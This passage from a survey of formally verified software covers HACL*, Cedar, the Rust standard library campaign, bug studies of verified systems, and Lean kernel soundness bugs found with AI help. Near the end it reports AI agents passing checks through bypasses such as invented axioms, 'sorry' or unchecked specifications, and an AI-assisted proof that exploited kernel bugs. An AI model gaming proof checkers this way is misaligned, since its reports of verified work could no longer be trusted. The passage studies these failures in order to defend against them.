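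Firefox takes about 17 of its cryptographic algorithms from the HACL\* library. Python adopted many of the library's routines after a vulnerability in its own hashing code, and the Linux kernel uses one for the private-networking software WireGuard. A related tool, EverParse, generates verified code for reading incoming data. Since 2021, every network message entering or leaving virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud has passed through code generated by EverParse. The developers produced these 30,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of specification and report five years without an incident.

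Adopters had requirements beyond the proofs. Microsoft's product teams required that the new code be no more than 2% slower. Python's developers needed HACL\* to handle running out of memory, which the original proofs had assumed would never happen, so the HACL\* team changed both the code and the proofs. The library also checks some conditions while it runs, because ordinary C programs may call it without meeting the preconditions its proofs assume.

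The team did not finish the hardest part of the original plan. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, begins with a handshake in which two computers agree on secret keys. The team wrote a detailed proof on paper that the key calculations are secure, but never connected it to its handshake code. Nobody on the team was an expert in everything the proof required, including the protocol, the low-level code, the cryptography and F\*. Another project, Bert13, later used several tools to complete a similar proof for a new implementation in Rust. Even so, Ahman and colleagues write that a single theorem covering the security of TLS "remains elusive".

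### Cedar

Cedar is a language in which developers write rules about who may do what in an application, such as which employees may open a file. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which created it, uses it in its service Amazon Verified Permissions. Its engine answers "allow" or "deny" to each request according to a short specification:

Allow ⇔ at least one "permit" rule applies, and no "forbid" rule applies.

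Cedar denies a request if no rule applies, and one applicable "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain in *How We Built Cedar* (2024) that they proved this about a simpler model of the engine, written in a verification language, first Dafny and later Lean. They didn't prove it about the engine itself, which is written in Rust for speed. They also proved that rules accepted by Cedar's validator, which checks them before use, can't cause certain errors when they run.

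The Cedar team checks that the engine matches the model by generating large numbers of random rules and requests, running both programs on them and comparing the answers. The team found four bugs in the validator while writing the proofs. They found 21 more in various parts of Cedar through random testing, which included parts that have no model.

Checking the running code against the model with random tests takes much less work than proving that they match, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the model and the engine disagree on one random request in a million. After ten million independent tests, the chance of having missed the disagreement is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 0.005%. If they disagree on only one request in a trillion, that chance rises to 99.999%, and an attacker may deliberately search for such a request. Still, random testing let AWS keep fast, ordinary Rust code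 that its engineers could maintain, and it suits teams that can't rewrite a program to make it provable.

### The Rust standard library

The projects described so far verified software that experts had designed with proofs in mind. A more recent campaign started instead with existing code, the Rust standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to perform operations that the compiler can't check. The library has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 that use unsafe code internally.

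*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first sixteen months of a campaign to verify the library, starting in November 2024. The Rust Foundation runs the campaign as an open contest. Each challenge names functions to verify, lists the permitted assumptions, sets conditions for success and offers a financial reward. A committee reviews the solutions and adds accepted ones to a copy of the library, where verification tools recheck the proofs whenever someone proposes a change. By March 2026 the organisers had published 29 challenges and received over 450 proposed changes, from at least 21 outside contributors at four institutions.

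Contributors wrote 725 proofs by hand for a tool called Kani, but progress levelled off around October 2025. The organisers then built Autoharness, which sets up Kani's proofs automatically. For each suitable function, it writes a short program that calls the function with symbols standing for every possible input. Kani follows all the function's possible paths and checks for errors such as reading outside an array or using uninitialised memory. It repeats loops up to a fixed limit and reports failure if a loop could run longer.

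Autoharness attempted 16,748 of the library's 33,955 functions and skipped the other 17,207. Of those it attempted, 11,970 passed, which is 35% of the whole library. The share is much lower for the functions most likely to contain memory errors.

| Kind of function | Approximate number | Passed automatically | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7,500 | 806 | 11% |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 3,000 | 970 | 32% |
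| Other safe functions | 23,500 | 10,194 | 43% |

The hand-written proofs add several hundred functions to these totals. Across both methods, 989 functions have proofs against a written contract, with preconditions and postconditions like those of the largest-element function. The other functions were checked only for certain memory errors, so a function could pass while returning the wrong answer. Cook and colleagues treat 622 of the unsafe functions as candidates for further review because they passed without any preconditions. These functions may be harmless, or Kani may not check for the danger that made them unsafe.

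Contributors used another tool, VeriFast, for a much more thorough proof covering 19 functions of the library's linked list, a structure in which each element stores the memory addresses of its neighbours. The proof holds for lists of any length and rules out loops in the chain. It doesn't yet check all of Rust's rules about two references to the same memory.

The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues credit Rust's existing tests and Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects undefined behaviour. That is plausible for simple functions, which can be tested thoroughly. But developers have reported more than 74 soundness bugs in Rust over the past three years, so the result is probably also due to what the campaign left out. More than half of the skipped functions are generic (they work with many types of data), and Kani can't check for shared-memory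 errors between parallel tasks. Nobody has yet completed either of the two challenges about parallel code. The functions that failed could also include a real fault, since the organisers classify some failures as "needs contract" without treating them as bugs.

Contributors found errors in the library's documentation and safety labels. Some functions lacked an "unsafe" label, some comments gave the wrong conditions for safe use, and some documentation was wrong about when a function would stop with an error. Tests rarely reveal such mistakes because the code may work perfectly. But to write a contract, someone has to state exactly when a function is safe, and the tool then compares that statement with the code. The campaign also found that some low-level arithmetic operations gave wrong results, but it found these errors by randomly testing 565 operations, not by formal proof.

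### Keeping proofs up to date

The people who maintain these systems describe proof upkeep as a steady burden, although they rarely report how many hours it takes.

seL4's proofs began at 200,000 lines and had passed a million by the time of Andronick's *The seL4 Verification Journey* (2022), as the kernel gained features and support for new processors. New features can arrive long before their proofs. seL4 has a version for systems that mix safety-critical and less important tasks, as cars do, and in March 2026 Heiser still described it as unverified. Proofcraft has since finished its correctness proof for RISC-V and plans to adapt the proof for 64-bit Arm. Until then, Arm customers have to choose between the new features and a verified kernel.

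Project Everest provides the most detailed evidence about solver-based proofs. These proofs still work after many small changes because the solver searches again. But the team also found them fragile in the way de Moura described, and even renaming a variable could make a proof fail. The team therefore kept using a 2019 version of Z3 until 2024. It also kept HACL\* on an old version of F\* while the language was changing quickly, and then needed nearly a year to update the library.

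Zhou and colleagues, whom Ahman and colleagues cite, found that between 2% and 5% of proofs in several projects could fail in this way. Ahman and colleagues think the rate in their own code is far lower, because with 600,000 automatically proved conditions, even a rate of 0.001% would cause about six unexplained failures in a typical build, and they don't see that many. But the two estimates measure different things, since Zhou and colleagues deliberately altered the solver's input to see which proofs would break, while a normal build repeats most proofs unchanged. Ahman and colleagues also acknowledge that their low rate took a lot of work and that newer proofs fail more often.

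Sometimes a team decides that updating its proofs isn't worth the effort. Years after writing HACL\*, its developers learned that adding zero to a null pointer was undefined behaviour in C. Correcting their model of C would have affected so many proofs that they ran extra tests instead. The C standards committee later made the operation legal. The developers also built a better system for reasoning about memory, but moving all their existing proofs to it would have been too much work.

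The Rust campaign rechecks its proofs automatically and periodically copies changes from the official library, but its published results use a version from October 2025. Rust releases a new version every six weeks, so by March 2026 the results were three or four releases old. Cook and colleagues conclude that proofs will keep up only if Rust's own developers maintain them alongside the code. Similarly, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only when its model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date.

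Several veterans of Project Everest co-wrote *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that frequent code changes still force "tedious updates to the proofs", and that engineers worry about maintaining code generated by verification tools. Its new approach verifies Rust code as programmers wrote it and uses AI agents to repair the proofs.

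### How the systems meet the seven requirements

The table compares the five systems with the requirements from the first section.

| Requirement | seL4 | CompCert | HACL\* | Cedar | Rust standard library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification | Strong: security proofs support it | Strong, but relies on long definitions of C and processors | Strong: follows published standards | Strong for its short decision rule | Limited: 989 functions have contracts |
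| Link to the running code | Proof reaches machine code on two processor families | Proof reaches assembly code | Unverified translator and ordinary compiler | Random testing | Ordinary compiler |
| Sound checking | Small kernel, plus solvers for machine code | Small kernel | Large checker and solver | Small kernel for the Lean proofs | Several unverified tools |
| Valid assumptions | Hardware, start-up code and assembly | Source has no undefined behaviour; linker works | Callers and hardware behave as expected | Tests represent real requests | Models of low-level operations are right |
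| Sufficient scope | One core; no timing | No running time | Includes basic timing leaks; TLS handshake unfinished | Decisions and validation; other parts only tested | About a third of functions, for some memory errors |
| Affordable cost and upkeep | 11 person-years, then constant upkeep | About three person-years at first | Large expert team over several years | Proofs about a simpler model | Mostly automatic, but lags behind releases |
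| Evidence that outsiders accept | Public proofs; use in cars and defence | Use in nuclear plants | Use in Firefox, Python and Linux | Public model and proofs | Public proofs that anyone can rerun |

None of the five systems fully meets every requirement, but companies use all of them. Their customers evidently accept that they must still take some things on trust in exchange for fewer bugs. This trade-off suits unreviewed AI-written code less well, because most of these projects had experts who understood the code and had no wish to deceive the checker.

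The successes also don't show how verification would work for typical software. Except in the Rust campaign, the developers picked small or mathematically well-defined programs, and usually wrote them with proofs in mind. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 verified systems in use. The largest efforts in it covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines and took dedicated experts years. Projects that failed early are less likely to appear in such a survey. In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, Enyedi (2026) calls efforts like seL4's "economically infeasible" for most software components.

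Results can also look better on selected pieces of code than on whole projects. *SoK* tested six automated security tools on known bugs in programs for zero-knowledge proofs. Together, the tools found 46% of the bugs when run on the faulty code alone, but only 20% when run on the complete project. These tools search for bugs and mostly don't prove full correctness, so the figures don't carry over directly to systems like seL4. An ordinary company's billing system would pose further problems, such as rules that change every month and that nobody has fully written down.

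## Bug studies: defects in software that had been verified

Most of the evidence so far comes from the people who built the verified systems. Other researchers have looked for bugs in such systems, and three of their studies count and locate a total of 37 defects. None of the 37 involved code with a checked proof breaking the property that the proof covered. About two-thirds were in unverified code next to the proofs.

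### How the researchers searched

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with random programs. Their generator, Csmith, writes a C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compile the program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. The comparison works only if the program has exactly one meaning, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and must not rely on 52 kinds of choice that the C standard leaves to the compiler. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC, 202 in LLVM and a few in CompCert.

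*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a proof that the copies stay consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs after spending more than eight months reading the code and testing it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted disk writes.

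*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, an auditing firm that has an interest in the outcome because it has since released a rival to hpke-rs. However, the firm published many of the faulty lines of code, so anyone can check them.

The table sorts the defects by cause. It omits a few CompCert crashes because Yang and colleagues don't say where in the compiler these arose.

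| Cause | CompCert | Three distributed systems | libcrux and hpke-rs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified code around the proofs | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 |
| Wrong specification | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong assumption about the machine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Faulty tool or unchecked proof | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 13 | 37 |

### Unverified code around the proofs

A verified program still needs ordinary code to read from the network and write to the disk. Verdi's unverified code saved a snapshot of the server's data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, yet its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can do both. When an update arrived twice, the server applied it twice and could overwrite newer data. IronFleet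 had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs of this kind in it.

All six of the CompCert bugs in this group were in the front end, the part that reads the C text. One of them affected this line:

`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because it compared the two values as unsigned numbers, and −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover conversions like this one.

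libcrux had a more dangerous gap. It implements ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Anyone checking an ML-DSA signature must reject it if certain numbers in it are too large. For the smallest version of the standard, the limit is 130,994. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), a misplaced factor of two raised libcrux's limit to 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Tests with honest signatures would not reveal this, because an honest signer never exceeds the true limit. A malicious signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software refused.

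Cryspen fixed the fault in March 2026. Its proofs for ML-DSA covered 27 modules of arithmetic and encoding, but not the top-level code that decides whether a signature is valid. A customer who read "formally verified" on the label would probably have expected the proofs to cover that code.

HACL\* has a similar history. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of HACL\*'s creators, reports that the bugs users found were mostly in the unverified C code that accompanies the generated code. This C code is only about 1,800 lines long.

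Because the faults are concentrated in so little code, testers can focus on it. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundaries of what the proofs cover, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs in the study. However, they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests may do less well on a new system.

### Wrong specifications

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that discards repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification because the specification had never required each request to take effect exactly once. A request to add 1 to a counter would now add 2 if it were sent twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider that requirement part of the property they had proved, and they added a comment to the source code saying so.

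Deliberately breaking a program is a good way to find what its specification omits. The team also wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. Depending on the function, the tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to find a change like the one the researchers had made by hand.

Two of the libcrux errors were in the specification for ML-KEM, an encryption standard. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen, describes both. One concerns a step that expands a d-bit number y by computing 3329 × y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor and then discards the fraction:

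- correct formula: (3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
- libcrux's specification: (3329 × y + 1664) / 2ᵈ

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It belongs in the reverse operation, which divides by 3329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the specification gives 312, but the correct answer is 208.

The running code used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the error, which had been in the specification since August 2024. Nobody saw such a failure because the project's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant module without proof.

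*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern at AWS. Engineers there had written 169 small proofs about a C library of basic data structures, most of them covering a single function. The researchers reran all 169 with a second verification tool and 153 with a third. After a year they had found no new bugs in the library but multiple errors in the specifications. Their reports led AWS to review its existing proofs, where it found many similar errors. HACL\*'s developers also found mistakes in their specifications, twice in nine years by Bhargavan's account, and had to change both code and proofs.

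### Wrong assumptions about the machine

The formal model of a machine can leave out a limit that the real machine has. The PowerPC instruction that reserves memory for a function holds the amount as a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768. CompCert sometimes produced this instruction with −44,432. Its formal model of the processor set no limit, so the proof didn't rule this out. The assembler rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted.

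In Verdi, a function that lists the updates a slow server has missed calls itself once for every update. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed. Fonseca and colleagues group this bug with the unverified code, but Verdi's tools had generated the function from verified code. The proof didn't cover the function's memory use.

The libcrux error in this group concerns a processor instruction that multiplies x by y. The formal definition multiplied x by x instead. The developers had hidden this definition from the solver and supplied unproved statements about multiplication for it to use. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof resting on these statements is unsound. That seems too strong, since Symbolic Software itself says the statements describe multiplication correctly. But if a later proof also used the definition, the verifier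 would accept any claim, because the definition contradicts the statements.

Even build settings can break an assumption. When a number grows too large for its type, a Rust program built for testing stops with an error, while in one built for release the number normally wraps around and the program continues. hax, the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust into F\* for verification, models the testing behaviour. hpke-rs contained a bug of this type in unverified code. The library numbered messages with a 32-bit counter, which in a release build returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. It then reused values that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

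Timing leaks also depend on the build. libcrux shares this weakness with HACL\*, and Bhargavan acknowledges that Cryspen has no proof that the compiled program is free of timing leaks. The developers of the AI-written software in *The Prover Is the Judge* use tools that look for timing leaks in running code, but these tools can miss leaks that their tests don't trigger.

### Faulty tools and unchecked proofs

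IronFleet's build tool ran the verifier on each file and searched the output for the number of errors. It stopped reading once it found that number, so it missed a later line reporting that the solver had crashed. A crash therefore counted as a success, even for a program that asserted something false. IronFleet's download made such crashes likely because it packaged the solver, z3, with incompatible libraries. Separately, interrupting the verifier from the keyboard made it report no errors. None of these faults was in the code that does the logical reasoning.

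The libcrux example is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, all fit in a single bit. By default, the build skipped the proofs in modules that were slow to check, including this one. Symbolic Software searched the whole repository and found no setting or script that turned those checks on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

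Symbolic Software published this in reply to Bhargavan, who is also Cryspen's chief research scientist. Bhargavan had written that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that every change must pass verification again before developers merge it. The first claim is defensible if "code" means only the program that runs, because the four errors in the specifications and proofs did not make it incorrect. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the build settings. Bhargavan had also said that libcrux was an early release, that parts of it were unverified and that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to be more precise.

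The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says it proposed fixes and that Cryspen closed them, blocked its account and later adopted the fixes. An advisory from Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with AWS's verified cryptographic library and found the same kinds of failure in both. The two projects differed in how thoroughly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they checked the proofs automatically after each change. Both practices take little work compared with writing the proofs.

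In a second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), Kobeissi shows how a proof can pass and still miss a fault. The paper presents five small programs that compile, pass ordinary tests and go through hax without a warning. F\* fully accepted three of them, according to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026):

- In one, the program sets a bit that it should clear, and the next line tells the verifier to assume that the bit is clear. The contradiction lets every later condition in the function pass.
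- Another is a correct cipher that rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The proof library doesn't define rotation, so rotating by 15, 11, 7 and 6 would pass as well. Standard test data would catch that mistake.
- The third relies on the difference between testing and release builds.

Kobeissi constructed these programs, so they don't show how often such faults occur in real libraries. Symbolic Software also found that hax works as claimed on simple arithmetic and loops of fixed length, where F\* rejected code that violated its postcondition. But an AI agent searching for a proof that passes might find the same kind of loophole.

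### How often the proved part failed

Of the 37 defects, the oversized PowerPC instructions and the Verdi stack overflow come closest to being failures of proved code. In both cases, the proofs were valid for the machine as modeled, but the model left out limits of the real machine.

Fonseca and colleagues explain why code should rarely break a property that a verifier has accepted. Such a failure requires both a bug in the code and a bug in the specification or verifier that hides it. Suppose one function in ten has a bug, and one bug in a hundred matches a fault in the specification or verifier. Then only one function in a thousand would be both wrong and accepted.

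This protection is much weaker if the two mistakes have a common source. An AI agent that misreads a standard may write the same misreading into both the code and the specification. The protection also depends on an honest author. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's proofs exploit a bug in Rocq, but they assume that CompCert's designers would never do so on purpose.

### Comparison with unverified software

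Only Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on verified and unverified programs. They found no bugs in the optimising stages of CompCert, the verified compiler, after about six years of processor time, but they found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that proof reduces bugs. It covers only part of the C language, because the test programs, which Csmith generated, contained no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursive functions.

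Testing also improved the unverified compilers. In an experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.7 gave wrong results for about 300, and its successor for about two. LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so the lower error rate may not hold for other kinds of program.

The comparison is weaker for distributed systems. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 bugs in the protocols that keep the servers in agreement. They found none in the protocols of the three verified systems. These counts alone prove little, because if protocol bugs made up the same share of bugs in the verified systems, about 2%, a sample of 16 bugs would include none about 70% of the time. It is stronger evidence that the team spent months searching specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems without finding any.

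Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. The unverified systems were much larger, had far more users and offered many more features. Of the 555 bugs, 390 were in storage and management tools, where the verified prototypes had little or nothing comparable. Kobeissi's count of 13 has no similar count for unverified libraries to set it against, so it can't show whether libcrux and hpke-rs have more or fewer bugs than ordinary cryptographic libraries.

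## Audits of the tools: errors in proof checkers and solvers

Four of the 37 defects in the bug studies came from a faulty tool or an unchecked proof, and nobody had been trying to fool the tools. In 2026, people began using AI systems to look for errors in proof checkers. They found so many in Lean that its developers added new kernels with correctness proofs. Researchers also found errors in the solvers behind program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus. Most users of these verifiers still have no second check.

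### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced the proof to a short proof of False, from which any statement can be proved. De Moura (2026) explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

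In Lean, a proof is an expression whose type is the theorem it proves, so checking a proof means checking types. If the kernel skips the check for even one expression, it may accept a false theorem. The missing check concerned data types built from other data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle the tree, the kernel makes a copy of the list type with trees as its elements. Some types also have a parameter that their contents never mention, and the copy omits it. The kernel checked only the copy, so it could miss an expression of the wrong type in the omitted parameter.

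Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression. Kumar's file bypassed it with metaprogramming, in which a Lean program builds definitions and passes them directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting this feature, but De Moura refused because an attacker could also edit Lean's compiled files or memory, so the kernel must reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

nanoda did check the hidden parameter, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, that version didn't verify the name of the record's type. The proof placed an expression that exploited this bug exactly where Lean's kernel wasn't looking. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

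Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. They also found that lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug because Mario Carneiro had modelled its handling of these types on the official code.

Using two checkers protects well against accidents, because unrelated errors rarely coincide. The protection is weaker against an author who searches for errors, since that author only needs both checkers to have a bug at the same time, even if the bugs are different, and one file that triggers both.

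### More bugs found with AI

Three days before Kumar's proof appeared, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator, the recommended tool for suspicious proofs, was therefore safe from it. But Kumar's method could also fool comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2.

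Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's notes (2026) list twelve kernel changes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10. These changes fix five confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and one possible soundness bug. Two of the five confirmed bugs could get past comparator unless the user also ran another checker. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the errors in Selsam's first batch.

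De Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt, on August 24. The notes for version 4.34.0, from Lean (2026), describe three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and joined the results into chains. If A equalled B and B equalled C, it treated A and C as equal. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so the kernel's answer about A and C could depend on which questions it had answered before. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this inconsistency, and nanoda caught both.
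- Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. It must therefore stop anyone from extracting data from a proof, or two interchangeable proofs containing 0 and 1 would give 0 = 1. When the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a proof, it assumed that it wasn't and skipped this safeguard. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.
- Lean's runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program, counts how many places use each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make this counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

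All three exploits need deliberately constructed input, so an honest author is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The danger is greater for a company that accepts proofs from strangers or unsupervised agents. A notice from Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, quotes de Moura's comment that "This is going to keep happening" and compares the Collatz bug to a software supply-chain attack.

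People asked for most of these exploits. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without explicit instructions. He is well placed to notice such attempts, but some may have gone undetected.

### Verified kernels

De Moura (2026) announced the developers' main response on October 15 in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean 4.35.0 includes four kernels besides the official one, and the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with all of them. Two of the four, con-leche and con-ron, are verified.

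Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Each type stands for a set, and an expression of that type stands for a member of the set. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. The statement False stands for the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, because that proof would stand for a member of a set that has none.

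This rules out programming mistakes like the missing type check, as long as the set theory itself is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

The proof covers only con-leche's source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program accept something false. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, since a compiler bug is unlikely to affect Lean and Rust in the same way. Aeneas, a tool that verifies Rust code using Lean, then helped prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

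| Kernel | Proof about it | What users still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | None | Its C++ code, compiler and runtime have no exploitable errors |
| nanoda | None | Its Rust code and compiler have no exploitable errors |
| lean4lean | Unfinished | It doesn't share an error with the official kernel, whose design it follows |
| con-leche | Consistent, given set theory | The official kernel checked that proof correctly; Lean's compiler and runtime work |
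| con-ron | Follows con-leche's algorithm | con-leche's proof is right; Aeneas models Rust correctly; Rust's compiler works |

con-leche's proof thus depends partly on the kernel it is supposed to back up. A bug in the official kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to exploit it, and users can recheck that proof with nanoda.

Verification didn't make con-leche slow. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. By comparison, *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that lean4lean runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. One of the largest AI-written projects exceeds 50 million lines, and De Moura writes that external kernels can't yet handle projects of that size and need a way to recheck only what has changed. Most software projects would probably be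 small enough to check, since the seL4 proofs are just over a million lines.

con-leche soon had an important use. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Breitner recalls, mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche. By December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection to which Lean invites anyone to submit a kernel, held 36 checkers.

### Paulson's criticism

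Paulson (2026), a creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's design is partly to blame because its kernel does too much. In Isabelle and the related HOL systems, the kernel contains a few basic rules. Developers build recursive functions and complex data types from those rules, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't create a contradiction. Lean and Rocq put more of this machinery in the kernel. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison between "theft" and "honest toil" to argue that assuming a construction works is easier than deriving it, but each assumption could be wrong.

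Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers. Lean stores a complete record of each proof so that other programs can recheck it. HOL systems don't need such a record, because only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem", and it does so only by applying its rules. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing these records to always towing a spare car, and in the Collatz case the independent checker failed too.

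Two days later, in the first postmortem, de Moura answered the second criticism without naming Paulson. The false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. Stored proofs also let users check a suspicious file in a separate process, where a malicious program can't tamper with the kernel's memory.

Later events support de Moura on independent checkers. The independent checker nanoda caught Selsam's first batch of bugs and both exploits of the equality test, although it missed the one about extracting data from proofs. Paulson hadn't yet seen cases like these.

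Paulson has the stronger case on the size of the kernel. Several of the bugs were in the code for complex data types, which Breitner admits has "some hairy bookkeeping". Breitner has since written a tool that constructs every kind of Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the construction works. The tool caught the exploits of the equality test, and its approach is close to what Paulson calls honest toil. Lean's developers are also working on simpler kernels.

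Paulson doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of soundness bugs, and he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to users who care most about soundness. Switching to one of these has a drawback for a software team, because much of the recent work on AI-written proofs uses Lean.

### What to ask when a result was "checked in Lean"

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena Project, proposes four questions to ask when someone says a result was checked in Lean, especially if AI wrote the proof.

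1. *Does the Lean statement match the claim in ordinary language?* In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers could easily assume so.
2. *Does the code compile?* Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Buzzard also recommends compiling AI-written code in a sandbox, because it could delete files.
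3. *Does the proof use only the stated axioms?* Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends.
4. *Does a second kernel agree?*

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. For this small collection of proofs, apparently written in good faith, comparing the claims with the theorems was much more useful than running extra kernels.

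Answering the third question also takes some judgement. Under the new version, eight of the site's theorems depended on an extra axiom, `Classical.choice`, although their proofs hadn't changed. A routine proof in Lean's library had started to use it, and it is one of Lean's three standard axioms. A team should therefore check the list of axioms against a permitted set and not expect the list to stay the same.

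### Verification bypasses

The third question matters because practical proof tools let developers bypass verification. Developers need to do this, for example, to postpone a difficult proof or describe a library that the tool can't read. Lean and Isabelle have `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Besides `assume`, Verus has `external_body`, which makes it accept a function's specification without checking the function's code.

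Agents do use these features to pass checks. Philipp cites AutoVerus, an AI system for writing Verus proofs, which rejected 12% of its own candidate proofs as unsafe. In an AI cryptography project, agents invented axioms. Searching the code for forbidden words helps, but an agent may write the same bypass in a form the search misses.

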